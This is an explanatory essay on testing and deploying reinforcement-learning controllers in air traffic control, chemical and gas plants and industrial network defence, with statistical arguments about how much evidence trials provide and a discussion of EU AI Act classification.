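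A trial would randomly assign patients to doctors who see the policy's advice or to doctors who don't, so that hidden differences between the groups tend to even out. If mortality is 40 percent and the advice lowers it to 35, the trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would also measure the combined effect of the policy's recommendations and the doctors' decisions to follow or refuse them, which can't be measured from records.

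## Testing air traffic control agents like trainee controllers

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how two software agents took the simulator exam from the first course for trainee controllers at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. One agent follows rules and the other searches for good flight paths with an optimisation algorithm. Neither learned by RL, so their grades are not evidence about learned policies. But a learned agent could take the same exam, so it matters what a pass would prove.

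### The exam and its results

Trainees on this course must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (NM) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The course lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in fictional airspace. Trainees watch a radar screen and give spoken instructions to someone who plays the pilots. At the end, they do exercises they have not seen before.

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, rebuilt these exercises in its simulator, BluebirdDT. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) describe the simulator in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*. It can also reproduce real traffic over London, varying the speeds and climb rates of aircraft in line with past flights. For the exam, it instead copies the training college's more predictable aircraft. When the researchers replayed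 trainees' instructions in the simulator, the aircraft stayed within 0.3 NM of their original paths on average.

Each agent did three unseen exercises of 30 minutes. An instructor watched each one, graded four competencies on a four-point scale and gave written reasons. A certified assessor then read the reports and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in all four to pass:

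| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk is the rule-based agent, with rules its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon plans a series of waypoints and heights for each aircraft and keeps adjusting them. Both agents failed. Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's second result as close to a passing grade. Hawk did lack only one competency, but that competency was safety.

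Hawk did improve, but the results may somewhat overstate how much. The assessor noted three cases of aircraft missing the height agreed with the next sector in January, and none in August. The researchers seem to have used the same three exercises both times. Hawk could not practise on them, but its developers had read detailed reports of its mistakes in them.

Grades also depend on the instructor. To check how much, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs by trainees and agents. The average rank correlation between two instructors was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Carvell and colleagues call this agreement strong, though "moderate" seems a better word. Instructors agreed about as well on agents as on trainees. This shows that the grades are not arbitrary, but not that they predict how an agent will perform later, which a training school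 can at least check for its human graduates.

### How RL separates two aircraft

According to Pepper and colleagues, Project Bluebird has also developed agents with RL, but the two rounds of exams in 2025 did not include them. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) gives the best description of a learned controller in the same simulator. The policy directs two airliners flying at the same height along crossing or opposite routes.

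The state consists of ten numbers. Four describe each of the two aircraft: the turns needed to head for each of the next two points on its route, its distance from the centre of the route, and the time since its last instruction. The other two are the distance and direction from one aircraft to the other. Every six seconds, the policy can turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing.

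The reward has a penalty for leaving the route, a penalty for giving instructions in quick succession and a safety term:

safety reward = (D / 150 − 1) × e^(−(m / 5)²)

where D is the present distance between the aircraft in NM, and m is how close they will come if nobody gives another instruction. The safety term has a weight of 2, compared with 1 for staying on the route and 0.3 for limiting instructions. At the end of a run, there are bonuses for leaving the airspace correctly, for staying inside it and for using fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft.

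Suppose two aircraft are 60 NM apart and fly straight towards each other at 450 knots each. They will meet in four minutes. The policy's options look like this:

| Instruction | Closest distance | Weighted safety term, per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 NM | −1.20 |
| One aircraft turns right 10° | 5.2 NM | −0.40 |
| Both turn right 10° | 10.4 NM | −0.02 |

A single turn meets the 5 NM standard, but with almost no margin, so the second turn still earns more reward. Turning only one aircraft by 20 degrees would also separate the two by 10.4 NM, but that aircraft would be 10.3 NM off its route when they pass, and the airway extends only 10 NM to each side. If both turn, each strays by about 5 NM. After they pass, the policy has to bring both back to their routes.

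Each instruction resets the penalty for frequent instructions to its maximum, and the penalty then fades over a minute. Two turns in a row therefore incur less total penalty than two turns a minute apart, so the policy learns to give instructions in bursts. A separate program merges each burst into one command (the "action-stacking" in the paper's title), so seven right turns of 10 degrees become "turn right 70 degrees".

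A human controller might well leave both aircraft on their routes and move one of them up or down by 1,000 feet, but the learned policy did not have this option. Carvell and colleagues also trained a policy to change height, but only with one aircraft in the sky, so it never had to resolve a conflict. They note that most earlier RL research leaves out vertical control too. They also criticise the reward in an otherwise realistic system by Vouros and colleagues because it penalised only actual losses of separation. With such a reward, a plan that works only if the pilot turns at exactly the right moment scores as well as one with plenty of margin.

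### One lost separation in 100 runs

In 100 test runs, the policy let the two aircraft come closer than 5 NM once. A second policy, which could choose any turn up to 90 degrees directly, did so nine times after the same amount of training. This supports the researchers' argument that fewer options make training easier. But one loss of separation in 100 half-hour runs is far too many for airspace with only two aircraft. A loss of separation is not a collision, and pilots still have cockpit warnings, but those are meant for when air traffic control has already failed.

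The policy also gives too many instructions. It gave seven in the illustrated run, but the average over the 100 runs was 81, or about one every 22 seconds for two aircraft. That is about 41 per aircraft, well above the reward's limit of 30, so the policy must have missed the bonus for staying within that limit in most runs. A similar policy without the safety term, which only followed routes, needed about seven instructions per run. Apparently, the policy keeps correcting the predicted distance between the aircraft in small steps. On a real radio frequency, the pilot has to repeat each instruction, so a controller with ten aircraft would have no time for the other eight.

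Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, list this habit of constant small corrections among the main drawbacks of RL, along with the difficulty of explaining what a learned policy does. They credit action-stacking with reducing the corrections, but the averages suggest that it does so when the agent is following a route and hardly at all when it is avoiding another aircraft.

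### What three good exercises prove

Suppose both policies took a three-exercise exam and lost separation as often as they did in the 100 test runs. The better policy would complete all three exercises without losing separation 0.99³ ≈ 97 percent of the time. The worse one would do so 0.91³ ≈ 75 percent of the time, although it loses separation in nearly one run out of ten. If all we know about an agent is that it completed three exercises without a serious failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

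The exercises are harder than ordinary traffic, so they reveal more than three random half-hours would. Still, nobody would trust a human trainee on the evidence of three exercises alone. Examiners already know a lot about people, for example that a trainee who can separate two aircraft meeting at 70 degrees can almost certainly do it at 75. As with the collision avoidance networks, nobody can assume this of a learned policy.

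Trainees also have common sense, so their exam can leave a lot out. If a pilot reports smoke in the cabin, a trainee knows to give that aircraft priority, even if no exercise has ever included a fire. The RL policy cannot detect the smoke, because none of its ten numbers could represent it. It also cannot detect that a pilot has misheard an instruction. Trainees learn to check what the pilot repeats back, but the agents' exam did not cover this check, aircraft without a working transponder, or most negotiation with neighbouring sectors. Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and aircraft that stray into the airspace to future work.

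The exam also tests for mistakes that people tend to make, such as overlooking a conflict while busy with another. An agent doesn't get distracted in this way, so it can earn credit for avoiding errors it was never likely to make, while its own typical errors may not come up at all. For example, a neural network may turn an aircraft the wrong way at an odd combination of angle and distance, which an exercise that reliably exposes a tired or overloaded trainee won't necessarily include.

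A trainee who passes this exam moves on to advanced training and is still a long way from a licence, so it would be a mistake to treat an agent's pass as worth more than a person's.

### What the assessors noticed

The best argument for the exam is that the assessors found serious faults in runs where the usual safety statistic was perfect. Neither agent's safety report mentions any loss of separation, so an automatic count would have given both full marks. The assessors failed both on safety because the agents had not ensured separation, even though it held. They listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation for Hawk.

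Suppose an aircraft has to climb through the height of another. A controller could clear it to climb all the way, because it should be well past the other aircraft by the time it reaches that height. But it may not be if the pilot responds late or the wind is stronger than forecast. Controllers are taught to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed, which keeps them apart even if the radio fails. In a simulator where pilots respond promptly and aircraft climb as expected, both methods produce the same statistics.

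Such lapses are much more common than accidents, so counting them provides more information per hour of testing. Suppose that one lapse in 50 leads to a loss of separation in real conditions. Hawk's six lapses in 90 minutes would then mean about one loss of separation every 12 or 13 hours. Someone would have to watch for days to find that rate by counting losses, in a simulator realistic enough to produce them.

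This is a good reply to the claim that we can learn nothing about software from exams designed for people, but it works less well for rare failures. Assessors can notice a bad method only if the agent uses it during the three exercises, which cover a limited number of situations. When Hawk makes a mistake, the cause is usually a missing or faulty rule, which the developers can find and correct. A learned policy has no such rule to inspect, and six good decisions are weak evidence that the seventh will be good if nobody knows what the six have in common.

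Assessors may also give credit for familiar techniques. Hawk got better marks than Falcon for controlling in January, which Carvell and colleagues attribute partly to Hawk's more recognisable techniques. Assessors have good reason to prefer these, since colleagues and pilots have to work with the result. But a policy that imitates a controller's usual moves could look competent without having learned when they are safe.

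Large numbers of simulated runs can fill part of the gap. An agent would have to complete about 30,000 half-hour runs without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it fails in fewer than one half-hour in 10,000. BluebirdDT can simulate a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so these 15,000 hours of traffic would take 300 hours, or less than two weeks, on one machine. One failure in 10,000 half-hours would still mean roughly one a year in a sector open 14 hours a day. A search for failures, like the adaptive stress testing of ACAS X, would use the computer time better than random runs.

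These tests also need the assessors to define what counts as a failure. A test that counts only losses of separation will miss the same lapses as before. Kent and colleagues build a stricter standard into Mallard, an agent that combines rules with a search for safe plans. Before Mallard gives an instruction, it simulates the result with different winds, pilots who respond slowly and 15 minutes without radio contact. Mallard has not yet been tested in the exam, and it can account only for problems that its simulator includes.

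### Which advice controllers accept

An agent that fails the exam could still advise a controller, who would then be responsible for catching its mistakes. Much of the research on this role is about what makes controllers accept advice. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues present the main experiments of MAHALO, a European project that compared advice in a controller's own style with advice from RL.

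The participants were 34 working controllers in Italy and Sweden, and the analysis covers 32 of them. They first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised a program that recommended a turn for one of two aircraft on a collision course. The recommendation was *personal* if it was based on the controller's own earlier solutions, *group* if it was based on the group's solutions, and *optimal* if RL had produced it without any data from controllers.

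The system used the same kind of RL as the pump rig, but only to adjust a few settings of an existing formula, mainly how far apart the aircraft should pass and how far ahead to look. The formula then worked out the turn. Each controller had supplied too few examples to train a model, so the researchers wrote the personal advice without machine learning, based on patterns they found in the solutions.

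Controllers rated how much they agreed with each recommendation. The two test conflicts differed in the angle at which the aircraft met:

| Site and angle | Significant differences in agreement |
|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimal above personal and group |
| Italy, 134° | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimal above group |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group above optimal |

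Personal advice thus beat the RL-based advice in one case out of four and lost to it in another. The controllers' corrections were similarly split. In the 68-degree conflict, the Italian controllers changed the planned distance between the aircraft by 0.5 NM on average when the advice was optimal and by 1.6 NM when it was personal. The Swedish controllers changed it by 2.0 NM and 0.7 NM respectively. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their results don't support so strong a claim.

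The personal advice may not have been personal enough. Most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time, and in the 68-degree conflict the Italians rated the optimal advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was. The optimal advice was optimal only in the sense that it scored best on a particular reward, and its two versions had little in common. In Italy, the RL-based advice came early and aimed for 7 or 8 NM between the aircraft, while in Sweden it came late and aimed for more than 10, because the researchers had given the program different options.

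The distance a controller likes to keep did seem to matter. Controllers whose usual margin was close to the one in the optimal advice tended to respond to it more favourably. Of 84 comparisons between small groups, 11 were significant. About four would be expected by chance alone, so the general pattern is more believable than any single result.

Smaller studies give some support for matching advice to the person. In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, nine trainees accepted solutions like their own more often than other solutions. But TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about an earlier project, reports that controllers rejected even 61 of 256 exact replays of their own solutions (24 percent) when they thought the advice came from a computer. A similar rejection rate for a learned policy is therefore no sign that its advice is bad.

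### Explanations and unsafe advice

MAHALO showed its advice in three ways: as a line on the radar screen, with a diagram of the headings that would lead to a conflict, or with the diagram and a written explanation that included the planned distance. More explanation did not significantly increase acceptance or agreement overall, and if anything the ratings were lower with more explanation. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* also found no significant difference between two kinds of explanation, but it had only 16 participants and could have missed a moderate difference.

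This is not necessarily a failure. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, among controllers who saw the full explanation of the optimal advice, those whose own margin was similar typically left the planned distance alone, while the others typically changed it by 2.6 NM. The explanation seems to have helped the second group see that they disagreed with the advice, which is what a safety check should do.

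Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, draw a different lesson from the project. They see the greatest benefit in advice that is highly personalized and comes with little explanation, because controllers don't need to understand a system as long as it does the right thing. But a controller who sees only a recommended heading still has to judge whether it is wrong. The researchers do add that a system should not merely imitate its user and should explain its advice when it disagrees with them.

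None of MAHALO's conditions included deliberately unsafe advice, so its acceptance rates don't show how well controllers would catch an agent's errors. Matching advice to a controller's own style could make errors harder to catch. Suppose a controller usually leaves 6 NM between aircraft, and the system recommends a turn to achieve that but has missed a strong wind that will reduce the gap to 4 NM. The turn looks exactly like what the controller would have done, so they have no obvious reason to check it. An experiment like the one with intensive-care doctors could measure this danger by giving controllers unsafe advice, some in their own style and some in another controller's, and counting how much of each they reject.

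## Plants where the learned policy acts by itself

At two industrial plants, a learned policy adjusts the equipment without human approval. One plant is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where the policy controls part of a distillation column. The other is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Both use Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an RL algorithm that the Japanese automation company Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Most of the published information about the two plants comes from Yokogawa and its customers.

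### Two valves on a distillation column

The Yokkaichi column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, or the quality of the butadiene drops. Steam and waste heat from other processes heat the column, but the supply of waste heat varies, and rain or a sudden change in temperature disturbs the column.

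In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they tried and failed to automate the two valves that control all this. Operators therefore set the valves by hand. Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan says in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that they had to adjust them every 10 to 15 minutes.

Yokogawa (2022) reported that a learned policy had controlled the column for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, while operators did little more than monitor it. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the policy after almost a year of testing. Gopalakrishnan said in December 2025 that the policy had been running for close to three years.

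The main claimed benefit is a 40 percent cut in steam, but according to a footnote this covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's consumption. The saving is measured against manual control. Nobody had a working automatic controller to compare with, so it is unclear how much of the saving requires RL.

Everything the column made during the 35 days met the specification, but this is weak evidence that the policy improved product quality. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the result equalled average periods of normal operation, and that the column had already met the specification most of the time, apart from occasional brief upsets. If upsets came once every two months on average, the column would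 go 35 days without one about 56 percent of the time, even if the policy made no difference.

### Learning from about 30 trials

FKDPP builds on dynamic policy programming, which *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022) describes for robots. The method discourages large changes to the policy. At each update, it maximises

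expected reward − (1/η) × difference between the new policy and the old one

The difference is zero if both policies choose every action with the same probability. The number η sets how much each update can change the policy. In effect, an update multiplies each action's old probability by e^(η × estimated value) and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to open or close a valve, and early trials give estimated values of 2 for opening and 1 for closing. The probability of opening rises to 62 percent with η = 0.5 and to 99 percent with η = 5. A small η therefore limits how much a few misleading trials can change the policy, which helps when data are scarce, but it also makes mistakes in the policy slower to correct.

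"Factorial" refers to splitting the action into parts. Ten valves with five settings each have almost ten million combinations, but only 50 individual settings. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) combined this idea with a "kernel" method, which estimates the value of a new situation from similar ones, in a close relative of FKDPP. In a simulated chemical plant, the resulting policy performed about as well as a state-of-the-art model-based controller. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) later presented a version meant to keep improving even with badly chosen training parameters.

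Yokogawa says FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, attributes this to its built-in knowledge of plant control. A trial is presumably a whole run in the simulator, so the figure isn't comparable with the pump rig's 2,000,000 steps. Needing only 30 trials is convenient for engineers, but rare events may not occur in so few. Unless somebody deliberately included it, an upset that occurs in one trial out of 100 would have about a 74 percent chance of not appearing in any of the 30.

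The sources disagree about how much the simulator's accuracy matters. Gopalakrishnan says FKDPP does not depend too heavily on an accurate simulator because it can use the plant's past behaviour. Nian and colleagues expect a policy's performance after simulator training to depend strongly on the simulator's accuracy. Yokogawa is closer to their view, warning on its own product page that training does not guarantee the best control model and that performance varies with the equipment and the quality of the data.

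Gopalakrishnan also describes boundaries that the policy cannot cross, but the mechanism he explains is a penalty that grows as the plant moves away from the desired outcome. Like the penalty for unsafe drug doses, this discourages bad actions but does not rule them out. A firm limit has to come from outside the reward, for example from a safety filter or the plant's control system.

### From the simulator to the valves

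The 35-day test came at the end of an 18-month project. Engineers first built a simulation of the plant from its design information, and the policy learned to control the simulation.

They then checked the policy against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems occurred. This check can expose absurd actions, but the plant's records, like the hospital ones, contain only the results of what people did.

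In the next stage, the policy received live data and proposed valve settings. Operators entered them into the control system by hand and could still refuse a bad one. Yokogawa and the plant checked whether the column was stable, the product met the specification and experienced operators were satisfied with the proposals. Yokogawa's accounts do not include the number of refusals, which would be one of the best indications of how the policy would perform alone.

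The engineers connected the policy to the valves only after that, through the plant's existing control system. They left the interlocks in place and planned what to do if the policy malfunctioned. Hasegawa adds that the plant's technical team first confirmed that the policy interacted correctly with the alarm and safety systems. The companies had agreed to count the test as a success if the policy ran the column for at least 30 days before the scheduled maintenance. Gopalakrishnan expects a typical deployment to take one to two years, largely because of the testing.

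The sources seem to disagree about whether the model was replaced after the maintenance. The 2023 announcement cites as a benefit that the same model could stay in use even though the plant had been modified. But according to the interview with plant staff, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. If the new version controlled the column for the rest of the year, that year is good evidence for the new version, but it does not show that the old one would have coped with the modified plant.

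### Removing acid gas at Fadhili

Raw natural gas often contains carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is highly toxic. An acid gas removal unit washes the gas with an amine solution that absorbs both, then heats the solution with steam to release the absorbed gases so that the plant can reuse the solution. Too little amine or steam leaves hydrogen sulphide in the natural gas, while too much wastes energy.

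Yokogawa (2025) reports that several FKDPP agents now control this process together at Fadhili. The companies introduced them in three phases, covering more of the unit each time. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, engineers first tested the agents in a simulator against a wide range of disturbances and checked their behaviour near the operating limits, and the interlocks remained fully intact. The article does not name a source for these details or list the disturbances, so it is hard to know how demanding the tests were.

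A phased introduction is particularly useful with several agents, because agents that work well separately can interfere with each other. For example, if the steam pressure dips and two agents both open their valves to compensate, the pressure dips further and both open their valves more. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this problem.

Yokogawa claims reductions of 10 to 15 percent in amine and steam and around 5 percent in power, with far fewer manual interventions. It described these as initial results in October 2025, while a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement does not specify the baseline period or how the companies allowed for changes in the incoming gas.

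There is little independent evidence of how well the policy works. Engineer Live repeats the reported savings without measuring them. A Yokogawa executive wrote the Chemical Processing article about Yokkaichi, and the magazine later gave FKDPP an award. Engineers judged the entries on significance, novelty and breadth of application, which does not require measuring anything at a plant. The most convincing evidence from outside Yokogawa is probably that ENEOS Materials still uses the policy and wants to extend it to other processes. The company would be unlikely to do so if the policy were useless, but its satisfaction is weak evidence about the risk of rare accidents.

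### How much 840 hours can prove

The 35-day test lasted 840 hours. Yokogawa's accounts imply that it passed without an accident. If accidents happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in 840 hours is e^(−840λ). This probability falls to 5 percent when

λ ≈ 3 / 840 ≈ 0.0036 an hour

With 95 percent confidence, the test therefore rules out only accident rates above one in 280 hours, or about one every 12 days.

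IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines integrity levels for functions that keep equipment safe. For a function that operates continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take 3 / 0.00001 = 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or about 34 years. If a policy ran continuously for three years (about 26,000 hours) without a dangerous failure, that would show only that the rate is below about one a year.

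Testing at 100 plants at once would reduce the 34 years to about four months, but only if the results could be combined. Each plant has its own policy, trained for its own equipment, so a safe year at Fadhili is weak evidence that the policy at Yokkaichi is safe. For the same reason, testing would have to start over with each new version of a policy.

The calculation also assumes that the test hours resemble future hours. The 35 days were all in January and February, so a failure that only happens in a heatwave could not have occurred. Yokogawa says it observed no problems in the later months, which covered the other seasons.

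An accident count includes only the failures that nothing else stopped. If the policy nearly floods a column and an interlock shuts the column down, the policy has failed even though there was no accident.

An optimising controller is not a safety function, so it does not have to meet an integrity level. The interlocks exist because controllers fail. In the tank example, the control layer lost control of the pressure once in ten years, and the other layers compensated. But demonstrating even that rate by testing alone takes about 30 years, so the usual figure for a conventional controller has to come from experience with many similar ones, and nobody has comparable experience with learned policies.

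Counting interlock trips would give useful evidence much sooner. Suppose the interlock fails one time in 100. If the policy triggered it once every 280 hours, an accident would follow about every three years. Three years without a trip would show, with the same confidence, that the policy causes no more than about one trip a year, and so no more than about one accident a century. This assumes that the policy and the interlock fail independently. Yokogawa's announcements don't include the number of interlock trips.

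### When the plant changes

Every plant comes to differ somewhat from its simulator as deposits build up on heat exchangers, sensors drift or fail, and the raw material changes. Nian and colleagues point out that in a system that changes over time, a program has to keep exploring for its actions to remain optimal, which is hard to accept at a working plant.

Fouling could make a frozen policy hold the liquid at the wrong level, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose more heat lowers the level, and the policy opens the steam valve to 50 percent when the level is right, plus 2 percentage points for every 1 percent that the level is too high. If deposits then reduce the heat from any valve setting by a tenth, the valve has to be open about 55.6 percent to supply the same heat. The policy opens it that far only when the level is 2.8 percent too high, so the level settles there. If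 the deposits reduce the heat by a fifth, the level settles 6.3 percent too high, outside the range of plus or minus 5 percent that the Yokkaichi staff describe for their column.

A PID controller avoids this problem because it keeps adding up the error and opens the valve further until the level is right. A learned policy can do the same only if its inputs include something like the accumulated error.

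At Fadhili, a change in the incoming gas could matter more. Suppose the unit used to circulate 25 percent more amine than it needed, and the agents cut the flow by 12 percent, leaving a margin of 10 percent. If the acid gas in the feed suddenly rose by 15 percent, the old flow would have been enough, but the new one would be too low until the agents responded. The actual savings may come from better coordination with no loss of margin, but the published figures don't show this. Operators would need to know how much margin is left as well as how much amine they have saved.

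Failed sensors can be harder to detect because the policy may respond sensibly to a false reading. Gopalakrishnan says the Yokkaichi policy uses the outdoor temperature. If that thermometer failed on a freezing day and showed 35 °C, the policy might supply too little heat. A working level gauge would eventually reveal the mistake, but if that gauge failed, the policy could keep making the mistake worse.

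Interlocks limit the damage from all of these changes, as long as the danger shows up in something they measure. However, a needless trip is also risky, because operators then have to restart the plant, which involves unusual temperatures and pressures and steps they rarely practise. Suppose one restart in 2,000 releases flammable vapour. With one trip a year, a release would happen about once in 2,000 years. A policy that saves energy by running close to the limits and trips the plant every month would cause one about every 170 years, even if the interlock worked every time. Frequent trips also tempt staff to raise the limit or bypass the interlock. Keeping the policy further from the limit is safer but saves less energy.

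### Operators who no longer set the valves

The staff at Yokkaichi say they were not worried about the policy because they could stop it and return to normal operation. On this column, normal operation means setting two difficult valves by hand. An operator used to make an adjustment every 10 to 15 minutes, or 32 to 48 in an eight-hour shift. Now the policy makes them all, and the operators lose the practice they would need to take over, as Bainbridge warned.

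People who did this work for years may still be able to do it, but a new employee may never have done it. The problem will grow as experienced staff retire, and the plant's managers give those retirements as a reason for using the policy.

Yokogawa counts the end of manual control as a safety benefit because it prevents errors and reduces the operators' workload. This is plausible, since the old routine required 35,000 to 53,000 adjustments a year. If one in 10,000 were seriously wrong, operators would make about four or five serious errors a year. But a policy that prevents these errors can also leave operators less able to take over when it fails.

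Keeping some manual practice would partly solve this problem. If operators ran the column by hand on one shift in 20, they would share about 55 practice shifts a year, and the steam saving would fall only from 40 to 38 percent. They could also practise in the simulator the engineers built to train the policy.

Operators also have to know when to stop the policy. During the 35 days, several of them phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it, because they were nervous when it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. One staff member sees these moves as a chance to learn from the policy, and they may well be. But they also make mistakes harder to recognise, since an unfamiliar action may be either an improvement or an error. The staff now trust the policy and put its reliability at 100 percent, although no amount of testing could establish that figure.

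A written rule would help here. For example, it could allow any operator to stop the policy if the level left its permitted range or a sensor disagreed with its backup. The operator would not need to get permission or understand why the policy acted as it did.

### An agent that restarts water tanks

At both FKDPP plants, the policy makes ordinary adjustments and leaves emergency action to other systems. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes an agent, trained at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, that takes emergency action itself. It defends an industrial network against hackers and may restart parts of a running process to do so. Le and Stadler tested it on an emulated network, in which software stood in for three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks.

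There is a reasonable case for automating the response to attacks on a plant. An attacker who reaches a controller can disrupt the process, and a person may notice too late. Some attackers have also targeted the safety systems. Existing guidelines leave most of the response to human operators.

Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts, which measure the traffic between different parts of the network. It can then do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its password and network address. Training minimises a total cost:

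| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a computer | 0.2 per step |
| Attacker has gained access to it | 1.5 per step |
| Attacker has learned from it how to control the tanks | 3.5 per step |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank process | 10 per step |
| Agent resets a computer | 2 |
| Agent resets a tank process | 3 |
| Agent resets everything | 12 |

Because the agent can't observe the attacker, the best version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them after each set of counts. Against three types of attacker, it did nearly as well as an agent that could observe everything, and in simulation it beat a simple threshold rule.

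But none of the six counts measures the water in the tanks. Resetting a tank process carries a penalty of 3 whether the tank is half empty or about to overflow, and in the model the process returns to normal at once. Suppose the water is 20 centimetres below the rim and rising by half a centimetre a second when the agent reboots the controller. If the inlet valve stays open and the reboot takes a minute, the tank overflows, but the agent would still record a successful defence.

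Resetting everything is riskier because it restarts the operators' displays and both controllers together. For a short time, the operators might be unable to see or control the tanks. Any interlock that ran on one of those controllers would also be out of service.

The costs also justify resetting a tank on weak evidence. A corrupted tank costs 10 per step and a reset costs 3, so even over a single step, a reset lowers the expected cost once the probability of corruption exceeds 30 percent. At that threshold, seven resets in ten would interrupt a healthy process.

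The published tests also don't show how often the agent would reset equipment when there is no attack, because every test run included an attacker. A real plant may go years without an attack. An agent that wrongly reset something in one out of every 1,000 half-minute intervals would do so about three times a day.

The agent's model of network traffic is also incomplete. Le and Stadler estimated that a full model would need about 100 million measurements, but they had only 40,000, collected over 14 days. They assumed instead that traffic depends only on what the attacker is currently doing. But resets also create traffic, for example when a controller's new address has to reach the displays. The agent could mistake this traffic for another attack and reset the controller again. The agent still performed well on the emulated network, which included such traffic, but somewhat worse than in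 simulation.

Another weakness, Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, is that the agent relies on a description of the attacker's behavior to update its guesses. She suggests that the most useful part of the work may be the estimate of how far an attack has progressed, which a control room could display without using RL. An operator who saw that a controller was probably compromised could check the water level before restarting it.

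Le and Stadler say that their agent does not yet consider operational safety, and they plan to add safety constraints and test it on an industrial testbed. Until then, it would be more cautious to let the agent reset office-side connections by itself but require an operator to approve any reset of a tank. The agent's actions would first have to distinguish between the two.

### What a lack of accident reports would mean

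If accident databases showed no physical harm caused by learned policies, that would be weak evidence of safety, because so few plants use such policies. Suppose 20 plants had each used one for two years, and the policies caused serious accidents at the alarming rate of one per 100 plant-years. The probability of no serious accident in those 40 plant-years would still be e^(−0.4) ≈ 67 percent.

Accident reports might also omit the policy's role. If a column floods, an investigator may find an open valve and a failed level gauge and write "control system failure" in the report. A database search for "reinforcement learning" would then miss the accident. If reports identified the policy in only a quarter of such accidents, the probability of finding none in the example would rise to 90 percent.

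Companies have less reason to publish near misses, such as an interlock trip or an operator stopping the policy just in time, though these events would reveal a dangerous policy soonest. Even a report that mentions a learned policy would not establish whether the policy caused the accident, since it may have responded correctly to a faulty sensor reading or taken over a plant that was already in trouble.

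Investigators could answer such questions if plants recorded, for every trip and manual takeover, whether the policy was active, which version was running, what measurements it received and what it did with the valves. They could then replay those measurements through a conventional controller to help determine whether the policy had made the difference.

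## What laws and safety standards require

The law's classification of a learned policy largely determines whether a plant has to keep such records or prove anything about the policy before using it. Suppose a gas plant in the EU wants an RL adviser for an acid gas removal unit like the one at Fadhili. The adviser recommends amine and steam settings, which an operator accepts or refuses. Engineers retrain it every quarter on the plant's latest records, and it doesn't change between retrainings. If too much hydrogen sulphide gets through, an independent interlock closes the valve to the pipeline.

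The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Most of these requirements apply to the provider, the company that develops the system, and some apply to the deployer, the company that uses it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component and the dates from which the requirements apply. It has been in force since July 27, 2026.

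### Whether the adviser is high-risk

AI used in the supply of gas is high-risk only if it is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a system can be a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

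An adviser sold as a way to save steam does not have a safety purpose. It is harder to decide whether its failure would endanger anyone. A bad recommendation can send hydrogen sulphide towards the pipeline, but only if the operator accepts it and the interlock then fails. The definition does not specify whether to take these safeguards into account. If they are, hardly any adviser counts as dangerous; otherwise, almost every adviser in a hazardous plant does.

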